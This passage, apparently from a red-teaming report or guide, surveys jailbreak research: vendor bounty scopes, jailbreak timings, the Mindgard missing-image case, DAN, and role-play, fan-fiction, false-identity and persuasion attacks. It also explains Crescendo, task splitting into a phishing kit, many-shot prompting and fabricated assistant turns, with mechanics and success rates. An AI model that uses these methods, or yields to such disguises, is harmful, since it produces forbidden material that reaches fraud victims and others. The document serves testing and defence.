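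Piao and colleagues describe Google's and Microsoft's policies up to August 2025. Google excluded jailbreaks because, it said, a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It directed reports of abuse to a separate reward program. Microsoft had a severity table for AI vulnerabilities and defined one of them, an adversarial perturbation, as an input that leads to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Many jailbreaks would not meet that definition because they work only some of the time.

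These rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, and Microsoft made the most. Anyone relying on a particular exclusion should check the company's current page and keep a dated copy.

### How much longer the defended harms take to break

The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that these choices affect how well companies protect their models. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden answers roughly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. They have found one in every system tested. The time they need roughly indicates how strong the safeguards are.

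In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, compared two kinds of request on the same model. Experts needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, the narrow subject its developer had worked to defend, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Someone who reads only about the biological tests in a company's published safety results might think the model very secure, even while people on social media are posting toxic replies from it. Davies gives this as a reason why outsiders find it hard to judge how easy jailbreaking is.

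The Institute has also compared two models released six months apart, using biological requests. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the later one, the work took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve a lot in a short time, at least in one of the most heavily defended areas.

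Better models alone don't seem to explain the gain. In data from a public attack competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Davies credits targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Companies invest very different amounts. The experts needed about 30 minutes to break one recent model and about five hours to break another from a different provider.

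Time is a rough measure, as Davies admits. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, so an attack that takes an expert ten minutes could take a novice a week. The ten minutes for the earlier model also partly reflect a public attack that its developer hadn't blocked. The Institute notes that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that a novice could use it.

The timings also don't prove that adding a harm to a test's scope makes a model safer. Companies may choose to test harms they have already decided to defend against, as Anthropic does when it limits its bounty to jailbreaks of its classifiers. Some harms are also easier to defend against. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a monitor can block such questions without annoying many customers. But requests for a persuasive email to a company's customers are extremely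 common, and some of them come from fraudsters, so a monitor that blocked them all would annoy many customers. If a company added fraud to its scope now, its timing for fraud would probably not reach five hours by spring.

Even a category that is in scope can have gaps in its protection. The UK AI Security Institute found malicious requests that models answered directly, with no jailbreak. A red team that goes straight to elaborate attacks might never notice these gaps.

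### Pictures from a missing attachment

In the spring of 2026, people began sharing a prompt that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached image when they had attached nothing. ChatGPT often made up a picture, and many of the results were strange or frightening. Android Authority traced the prompt to a post on X by a user called Kris Kashtanova.

Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, got much worse images from ChatGPT after changing a word or two in a prompt. The BBC reported the case in June, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, had produced pictures of a dead young woman covered in blood and of another woman tied up and gagged. Other pictures contained nudity and sexual poses. The prompt hadn't named any of these subjects.

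Peter Garraghan, who founded Mindgard, described the prompt to the BBC as a "perfectly innocent-looking instruction". That slightly overstates its innocence. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the prompt also told the model that its restrictions no longer applied. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) adds that the wording led ChatGPT to treat the missing picture as extremely graphic. The request was innocent only in that it didn't openly ask for violence or sex. It relied on a false premise about the conversation, which makes it a form of context manipulation, although it resembles a document attack without the document.

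Mindgard's researchers told OpenAI about the prompt in May and received only an automated response. They believe OpenAI then tried to block it, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes and still got disturbing pictures. OpenAI was also working on having ChatGPT ask the user for the missing image, according to Adepu in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images*.

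Mindgard would benefit commercially if companies decided they needed independent red teaming, and it chose which pictures to publicize. But the BBC saw some of the pictures, and OpenAI acted on the report.

One prompt in ordinary English was enough, so even a test limited to short English exchanges could have found the problem. Tests with other limits would have missed it. A test limited to biological weapons or to written replies wouldn't have covered violent images. A list of direct requests for violent images wouldn't have included a prompt that didn't mention violence. A check on uploaded files would have missed the prompt because no file was uploaded.

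The case also didn't clearly fit OpenAI's bounty program, which excluded jailbreaks, as well as content-policy breaches that had no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Mindgard might have argued that the case fell under the exception for flaws with a discrete remedy, since asking for the missing file is one. Whichever channel Mindgard used, OpenAI responded more fully to a journalist's question in June than to Mindgard's report in May.

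### The arguments for a narrow scope

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for their exclusions. Eight vendors said a reported problem had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Severity is probably the best reason for a narrow scope. Help with a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths, while a rude reply harms almost nobody, so a company that can defend only one area properly should start with biological weapons. Davies makes a related distinction between a single toxic reply and a universal jailbreak that someone can use throughout a long harmful process.

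But a jailbreak is a method, so a rule that excludes jailbreak reports excludes serious harms along with trivial ones. Convincing phishing pages are much worse than a rude reply, and their victims may never have used a chatbot, so Google's point about the user's own session doesn't apply to them. Ranking harms by severity alone also ignores how common they are. Frightening a former partner isn't a trivial harm, and presumably far more people want to do that than want to make a pathogen.

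A different kind of objection is that jailbreaks have no discrete fix. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty code and correct it. A jailbreak results from how the model generalizes from its training, so blocking one wording may leave thousands of others. In its security policy, OpenAI describes model problems as unsuitable for bug bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Mindgard's success with slightly altered prompts supports this argument.

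Piao and colleagues are more critical. They think such statements suggest that companies are shipping products they acknowledge they can never fix, at least not directly. They compare this to the software industry's habits, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They recommend that vendors track safety reports and usage, and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm, but they don't call on companies to pay for every content problem.

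The lack of a discrete fix is a weak reason for a red team to leave something out. No single fix will stop role-play from working for fraud, but testers can measure how often it works before and after a change in training. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours didn't depend on a single fix either. The Institute attributes this kind of progress to better safety training, additional monitors and faster repair of the universal jailbreaks that testers find.

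Jailbreak reports that others can't reproduce are a problem, and one of Mindgard's is an example. The company found that a similar prompt worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, reported it on June 12 and again got an automated response. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a July video in which the jailbreak still worked. But when Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually produce forbidden images.

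A jailbreak could fail for a reviewer and still work for a user. Suppose a prompt works one time in ten and the attempts are independent. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing five refusals, and might well reject the report. A user who tries it twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success. A bounty program needs some threshold for deciding whether to pay, but a red team can record one success in ten attempts without having to accept or reject the finding.

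Limited staff is the most defensible reason for a narrow scope. A plan with ten harms, five methods (the open request and the four routes), two lengths, four languages, three channels and two versions of the system has 10 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a document attack with no way to upload a file, but twenty attempts at each of even half the combinations would come to 24,000 attempts. If a company divided its testers' time equally among all the combinations, it would not have enough to test any of them well.

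Software testers often handle this problem by making sure every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Pairing each of the ten harms with each of the five methods takes at least 50 combinations, and a plan not much larger than that can usually cover the other pairs too. It would miss problems that need three particular settings at once, but it would include phishing by role-play, phishing in a file and role-play in a low-resource language, all of which a narrow scope might omit.

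Public bounties add another burden, because anyone can send a report and somebody has to read it. GitHub now has a public and a private bounty scheme, a change Hale (2026) described in July in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A similar flood of jailbreak reports, many impossible to reproduce, would take reviewers away from more serious work. This is a fair reason to make outsiders apply, as Anthropic does, but it has little bearing on what a company's own testers should try.

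Some outside researchers can also find rewards elsewhere. Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest in October, with $300,000 in prizes for tactics that jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But contests have their own scopes, and a company can't assume that contestants will test for the harms it left out of its own scope.

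Checking the excluded harms needn't take long. The Institute's experts took about ten minutes to break one model outside biology. At ten minutes each, one expert could try about forty excluded harms in a working day. Any harm for which the model's safeguards failed that quickly would be a good candidate for the next full test.

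## Role-play, fiction and false identity

"Role-play" is a loose name for several ways of disguising a request. A user can give the model a persona (a character to speak as), set the request in a story, claim an identity or purpose for themselves, or apply social persuasion such as flattery or a deadline. One prompt often combines several of these, but each adds different text to the input, and a defence against one may do little against another. The table applies them to the parking-permit question.

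| Technique | What changes in the input | Why refusal may weaken | Legitimate use that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | An instruction to answer as someone else, such as a retired forger | Staying in character competes with refusing | Game characters, language practice, staff training |
| Fiction | The question becomes part of a scene, and the answer becomes dialogue or narration | Refusal training may include few harmful requests written as stories | Crime novels, screenplays, fan fiction |
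| Claimed identity or purpose | A statement about the user, such as a job inspecting permits | The request would be acceptable if the claim were true, and the model can't check it | Inspectors, nurses and security testers explaining their work |
| Social persuasion | Praise, urgency, an expert's approval or an appeal to friendship | In human writing, such appeals often come just before someone helps | Ordinary politeness and real deadlines |

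### "Do Anything Now" and what came after

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a 22-year-old student called Walker, who posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022. It told ChatGPT to play an AI with no rules, and ChatGPT answered questions it would normally refuse. Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, so they reworded it and posted numbered versions. DAN 5.0, from early 2023, added social pressure to the persona through a game in which ChatGPT lost points whenever it left the character and would "cease to exist" at zero. Users could not carry out the threat, but many reported that it worked.

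In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled the collection of 1,405 shared jailbreak prompts that Mustafa and colleagues cite. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 28 of which kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded on about 95% of forbidden questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though many of the questions were fairly mild. Across the six models, the most vulnerable topics were political lobbying and legal opinions.

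After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the technique itself.

Recent commercial models resist the old prompts much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play and several encodings, on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each model faced 46,956 attempts, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. By that standard, 0.17% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. These rates pool all six disguises, but even if DAN had accounted for all 80 successes against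 Opus 4.8, its success rate would have been about 1%.

Role-play works better against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight of these models, first directly and then disguised. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average. Role-play and templates were the most effective category at 35.7%, while encodings, commands to ignore the rules and small changes of wording were all between 12% and 15%.

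These rates are rough. In a calibration set labelled by people, the benchmark's automated judge flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, it would have flagged 37.9% of the replies in the main test even if all of them were safe, which is more than it flagged in any category. Its error rate in the main test must therefore have been lower, by an unknown amount. The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than the rates, although errors may also vary by category.

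### Taking a role-play prompt apart

DAN prompts contain so many instructions that it is hard to tell which ones matter. In August 2026, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated the parts. They wrote four role-play prompts, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and a historical case study. Each had three removable parts:

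- a persona and assignment, placed before the request
- a scenario around the request
- a closing instruction, which gave the task, its rules and the form of the answer

Including or omitting each of the three parts gives 2³ = 8 versions, from the bare request to the full prompt. The request has the same wording in all eight. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart for each one, with the same topic, grammar and output format. For example, the counterpart to a question about forging a permit might be about replacing a lost one. The researchers tested four fairly small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

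In the first comparison, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the bare requests, depending on the model and collection, but at most 10.4% of requests in a full role-play prompt. Some of that drop may be due to the system prompt, because the bare requests came with a short one and the role-play versions didn't, except for Gemma, which had no system prompt in either case.

The eight-version comparison avoids this problem because it treated the system prompt the same way throughout. Adding the scenario to prompts that already had the closing instruction raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the closing instruction to prompts with the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to prompts with both raised it by only 12.4 points.

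In these four prompts, the scenario and the closing instruction had larger effects than the persona, which therefore seems to matter less than the name "role-play" suggests. *Foot In The Door* (2024) gives an older explanation, that a persona changes how the model perceives itself, so that a harmful answer no longer conflicts with its role. This may still partly explain why role-play jailbreaks work, especially DAN, whose persona is an AI without rules.

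### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates this list layer by layer. The researchers averaged the states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless twins, which left a pattern that distinguishes the two groups. If r is this pattern for bare requests and δ is the pattern for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, their score is essentially

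(δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the pattern is as strong as it was without the role-play, and 0 means it has disappeared along that direction. The measurement was taken over the words of the request and again at the markers just before the reply begins.

When role-play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures are for AdvBench requests and the three models with enough cases of both kinds. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while processing them, but the distinction had much less influence when they began to answer. The researchers call the proposed link between the two stages a safety relay.

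This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives better than a simple failure to notice harm. The evidence is limited, though, because the scores are averages over groups of requests and don't show that a model recognized any particular request as harmful.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal states just before the reply but kept the prompt the same. In Llama, three attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of the text, accounted for much of the scenario's effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with their output from a prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on requests that hadn't been used to choose the heads.

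A defence based on this probably won't be ready soon. A broader change, meant to cancel the scenario's effect, also raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The study covers only English, four written prompts and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Fan fiction and gaps in safety training

In *Voices Across Registers* (June 2026), Luo, Shi and colleagues offer an explanation closer to mismatched generalization. A register is a way of writing suited to a particular setting, such as a diary, a screenplay or a slow romance. They argue that models learn many registers in pre-training, but safety training includes few harmful requests written in those registers. If so, blocking individual prompts won't help much, because the gap covers a whole register.

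Researchers gave eight models 290 harmful requests, each set in a scene written in one of twelve styles of English fan fiction (stories that fans write about existing characters and worlds). The average attack success rate (ASR) per prompt was 73.1%, compared with 27.8% for six published attacks, most of which also used stories or an unusual style. Prompt length explains some of the difference. The fan-fiction prompts did about 3.1 times as well as the published attacks on average, but 2.2 times as well when the researchers matched the prompts for length.

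The results varied a lot by model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the fan-fiction prompts succeeded 90.7% of the time and the published attacks 15.3%. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, the rates were 56.7% and 53.3%, so changing the register barely raised the success rate.

Luo and colleagues say that their results are consistent with safety training covering these registers too little but don't prove it, since they couldn't inspect the training data. They took only one reply per prompt. A success needed votes from two of four judges, a more lenient rule than Franco's four of five, and one judge was a model that had also helped write the prompts. The 73.1% is therefore not comparable with Franco's rates.

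One of the two defences they also tried was a short safety reminder in the system prompt, which cut the fan-fiction ASR from 73.1% to 33.7% and the ASR of the published attacks from 27.8% to 8.0%. The researchers emphasize that the ratio between the two rates grew, and conclude that such defences steer attackers towards fiction. But the fan-fiction ASR fell further, by about 39 percentage points compared with 20. It seems more accurate to say that the reminder helped against both kinds of attack but left more of the fan-fiction attacks working.

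Their argument for checking outputs is stronger. A harmful request in this form can look almost identical to a normal request for a scene, so an input filter strict enough to block it would also block many ordinary writers. But a monitor that reads the reply has a chance of finding a working method if there is one.

### When the user claims to be someone else

Unlike role-play and fiction, a false identity doesn't involve asking the model to pretend; the user makes a false claim about themselves. The operators in Google's and Anthropic's threat reports made such claims, which the model can judge only by how plausible they sound.

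How much a claimed job should count depends on how often honest and dishonest people claim it. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a permit's security features work, and 100 of them are forgers. If 20% of the honest people mention a relevant job and 60% of the forgers invent one, then 180 honest people and 60 forgers make the claim. Forgers are 10% of everyone who asks but 25% of those who claim the job, so the claim is a reason for more suspicion. If only 5% of the forgers had thought of the lie, they would be under 3% of the claimants, and the claim would be reassuring. A claim that spreads online as a pretext should therefore become weaker evidence of honesty, even if just as many honest people still make it.

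A claim of authority can lead a model to refuse a harmless request as well as to answer a harmful one. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that adding unverifiable claims of authority to harmless requests made four small open-weight models refuse more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. A lawyer who explains why she needs an answer may therefore be less likely to get one than a lawyer who just asks. The suggested reason is that these models already come close to refusing harmless questions about crime, and the added claim is enough to make them refuse.

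Claiming to be the model's developer is a special case of false identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines whether a model that acknowledges it can't authenticate the user will still invent a verification test, and whether passing that test changes what the model permits. A quiz about the model's design, for example, can show at most that the user knows about language models. Red teams could check for the same behavior in any product that can't verify identity.

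### Persuasion experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study from the Wharton School, tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make restricted substances. The model complied in 33% of the conversations without persuasion and 72% of those with it.

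The main study in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, or 126,000 in total (3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500).

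| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking shares a bond with the model's character | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert asks | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
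| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that models learn these patterns from human writing and that training on human feedback reinforces them by rewarding cooperative replies.

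The researchers chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with, so the 51.3% figure doesn't apply to requests that models almost always refuse. Several control prompts cast the model as a chemistry student, so those comparisons measure what persuasion adds to a light role-play. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion, so the rest of the wording mattered too. Commitment, one of the seven persuasion principles, depends on an earlier turn, which makes it closer to gradual escalation. The other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

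*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), a September follow-up by another researcher, found more mixed results. It tested a technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for less. Nine commercial models received 60 requests for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which one best fits an accusation. After refusing the larger version, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also complied more often, but compliance fell by 23.0 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.0 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models showed no clear change.

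The technique didn't produce a significant gain on any of the six models that Jordan tested with refused requests from public benchmarks. Those requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models stopped refusing in 263 cases. Some of those explanations may be acceptable, so a tester who softens a request until the model answers should check that the answer still contains the forbidden content.

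Resistance to persuasion can also get worse between versions of a model. Franco rewrote 7,826 harmful requests with persuasive framings, including appeals to authority and hypothetical cases, and made one attempt per request against each model. The ASR was 3.00% for Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for the later Fable 5.1. A newer model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase, but a rise this large is a good reason to repeat persuasion tests with each release.

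### What to vary and what to hold fixed

To find out which part of a disguise works, a tester should keep the exact wording of the forbidden request while adding and removing the parts around it. The model version, system prompt, settings, monitors and judge should also stay the same, and each attempt should start in a new conversation unless history is part of the test.

A persona, a story, a claimed identity and persuasion can each be included or left out, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each request. Testing 20 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart of each, with five tries per version, would take 16 × 40 × 5 = 3,200 replies. A smaller test could start with the bare request, each part alone and the full combination. It should then remove one part at a time from the full prompt, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that a part with a small effect alone can have a large effect when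 combined with others.

If a model also complies with the harmful request when the role-play is removed, the disguise was not needed for the failure. Harmless prompts that use the same role-play show whether the model can tell a real request for fiction from an attack or refuses any prompt with a persona.

Several other comparisons are worth including:

- **Length:** add a neutral prompt as long as the disguised one, since length explained part of the fan-fiction result.
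- **Closing instruction:** test it separately from the story, since it had the largest measured effect in the role-play study.
- **Wording:** write each part in at least three ways, because Shen and colleagues restored blocked prompts by changing a few words.
- **Identity:** compare no claim, a relevant job and an irrelevant job. If the irrelevant job works equally well, the model is probably responding to the extra text instead of the reason.

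Because a controlled test like this covers only known disguises, some testers should also be free to improvise.

### Telling a safe story from a harmful answer in costume

A story about a crime isn't a successful jailbreak just because the model wrote it. The judge needs to decide whether the reply contains the forbidden result, and the MLCommons benchmark has a useful way to do this. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two questions. Legitimization is the extent to which the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement is the extent to which it helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. Applied to a request for a scene in a forger's workshop, the scores might look like this:

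| Reply | Legitimization | Enablement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tense scene with a nervous apprentice and no usable method | 1 | 0 | Safe |
| The same scene, but the forger dictates materials and settings in working order | 1 or 2 | 2 | Violation |
| A refusal, followed by the full method as a list of signs for wardens to spot | 0 | 2 | Violation |
| A narrator who urges readers to forge permits but gives no method | 2 | 0 | Violation |

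The last case is the most debatable, because a character can praise a crime without the story endorsing it. Human reviewers also disagree about such details. When nine of them scored 40 replies for the benchmark, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement.

One practical way to check instructions in fiction is to remove the names, dialogue and scenery and see what a reader could still use. An expert should then check whether what remains is correct, because a thriller can contain a convincing method that wouldn't work. Graders following the notes in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) likewise look for subtle factual errors and ignore disclaimers unless they change the content.

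Judges must also read the whole reply. In about a fifth of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that Franco's panel confirmed, the reply opened with a refusal, a warning or a statement of educational purpose. In one, the model declined because the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognize. A judge that read only the first few lines would have recorded a refusal.

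This check works less well when the text itself is the harm. Someone could change the names in a fictional character's threatening letter and send it to a former partner, even though the letter contains no instructions. Similarly, under the MLCommons rules, a reply can receive the top score for enablement if it contains complete, reusable material that is hateful, defamatory or in certain other categories. The rules are stricter still on the sexual exploitation of children, which a fictional setting does not excuse.

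## Long conversations and manipulated context

Commitment was the most effective persuasion principle that Meincke and colleagues tested, and it depends on an easier request in an earlier turn. Context manipulation uses the same effect more deliberately. The user puts most of their effort into the text before the forbidden request, and sometimes never states the request.

### How earlier text changes the next answer

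The model receives the conversation so far with each new message, so an earlier turn can change its answer as much as the newest message can.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, measured this on Llama-2 70B, whose open weights let them read its output probabilities. They tried to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, a mild example of forbidden output. They asked for a short history of English swearing, then for a history of the word, and then for a paragraph using "it". This model tended to begin with "Sure" when it complied and "I" when it refused, so they measured the probabilities of those openings.

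| Messages, in order | Compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three, but the last message says which word | Under 1% |

Opening the conversation with the history of swearing raised compliance with the same request, for a paragraph using "it", from 17.3% to 99.9%. The effect disappeared when the request named the word. The pronoun works because the earlier replies give it a meaning, while the message itself contains nothing objectionable.

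The researchers also fed the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. Compliance became more likely as the reply grew, except after a sentence that mentioned how controversial the word was. Compliance still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect didn't depend on one sentence. The experiment used a single old model and a fairly harmless request, but few others isolate the effect of the conversation history so clearly.

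### Gradual escalation

In Crescendo, a method from Russinovich and colleagues, the user opens with a general question near the forbidden topic, then asks for a little more about something in each reply. For the parking permit, the user might ask how councils make permits hard to copy, then about one of the features the model listed, then how forgers have dealt with it. If the model refuses, the user edits the message and tries again. Editing also deletes the refusal from the history, so it doesn't affect the model's later replies.

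The researchers first wrote the messages by hand, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task. The models included versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. They then had GPT-4 write the messages, with up to ten rounds per run and ten runs for each of 50 harmful requests. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro.

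Checking each user message on its own misses Crescendo because a question such as "how did they get round that?" is harmless in most conversations. Checking the model's replies is more likely to catch the attack. In two of the 69 manual successes, a filter on Gemini's output caught what the model had written.

Training against single-prompt attacks also protects poorly against multi-turn ones. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2% of runs against a small Llama model with circuit breakers, compared with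 64.2% without them. The researchers planned 20 runs for each of ten requests, but rates such as 55.6% and 7.1% imply that some runs didn't count.

To see why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's internal states. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on single exchanges. They then fed the model the final, harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations, along with more and more of the preceding conversation. As the history grew, the classifier labelled less of the reply as harmful, even though its words stayed the same. The biggest drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn. The researchers suggest that each step keeps the model in a state it associates with harmless text, but they warn that the classifier may have picked up some other difference between single exchanges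 and conversations.

Much of the work since 2024 has aimed to automate multi-turn attacks. Crescendo is now part of PyRIT, a free red-teaming tool, so a tester can run it without writing the messages. *THRD* (2026) lists several successors, including Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation at once, and X-Teaming, in which several models plan and refine the attack together.

Models have improved too. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo on 159 harmful requests in *MT-JailBench*, using a fixed budget and counting an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of the requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5. Safeguards around GPT-5 may account for part of that difference.

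### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

Splitting a task differs from gradual escalation because the messages don't have to move closer to the forbidden result. Our fraudster could ask for a login page, a polite email about expiring passwords and a script that saves what people type into a form, all of which web developers also ask for. He then combines them into a phishing kit himself, so the model never has to produce the whole thing.

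The espionage group and the Iranian operator in Anthropic's threat reports worked this way. Researchers have built automated versions, such as RACE. *THRD* reports that RACE turns a harmful question into a series of innocent-looking reasoning problems.

A check that looks at one message at a time can classify every part correctly and still miss that together they make a phishing kit. Making the check stricter would mostly inconvenience web developers. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can connect the parts, but not if the user spreads them over several sessions, accounts or rival models.

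Splitting a request demands more of the user, who must know which parts are needed and how they fit together. It probably suits an experienced fraudster better than a student with a prompt from a forum. It also makes the red team's results harder to judge, because the forbidden result may not appear in any single reply. A judge who reads only the last reply could record the attack as failed when the user already has everything he wanted.

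### Filling the context with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking also dates from 2024. The user fills the input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so a few examples are often enough to teach them a format, and here the examples set a pattern of compliance. Russinovich and colleagues say the method uses more than 100 examples because a few don't work well enough.

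Russinovich and colleagues compared many-shot jailbreaking with Crescendo on the same 50 requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded in 37.0% of attempts against GPT-4 and 35.4% against Gemini Pro, well below Crescendo's rates. But the comparison may be unfair to many-shot jailbreaking. Its inventors had published no code, so Russinovich's team rebuilt it with harmful examples from another collection. The recommended 128 examples also came to about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the standard GPT-4 accepted 8,000, so the team had to use a version with a larger limit and cut the number of examples to 100.

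Models now accept much longer inputs, so a user can fit in many more examples. The method may no longer work, though, because providers have had more than two years to train against it. MT-JailBench compares five later attacks but leaves this one out, so a red team needs to run its own test to see whether it still works.

A single-message check is more likely to catch this form of context manipulation than any other, since the examples are openly harmful and often arrive together. The check can still miss them if it processes only the end of a long message, if it accepts less text than the model does, or if the user spreads the examples over several messages. Testers should place harmful text at the beginning, middle and end of a very long input and see whether the check flags all three.

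### A false record of earlier turns

A user can also invent the earlier part of the current conversation, so that the assistant appears to have already agreed to help and perhaps written the first half of the answer. The user then asks it to continue. Unlike many-shot jailbreaking, which supplies a hundred unrelated examples, this method supplies one continuous account of what the assistant has supposedly just done.

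The user can paste the record into an ordinary message. On some APIs, the customer's software sends the full conversation history with every request, so the customer can also write the assistant's turns directly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies. They removed the markers identifying the assistant's turns from their five successful conversations and submitted each history as a single user message. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. These two small models apparently gave no special weight to their own earlier replies, which fits the research Willison reported on models failing to distinguish their own text from the user's.

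Bullwinkel and colleagues don't consider this a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would have to write the assistant's replies. But someone who already has a successful conversation can reuse its text. *M2S* (2025) is about converting multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which are much easier to run in large numbers than conversations that need an expert to conduct them.

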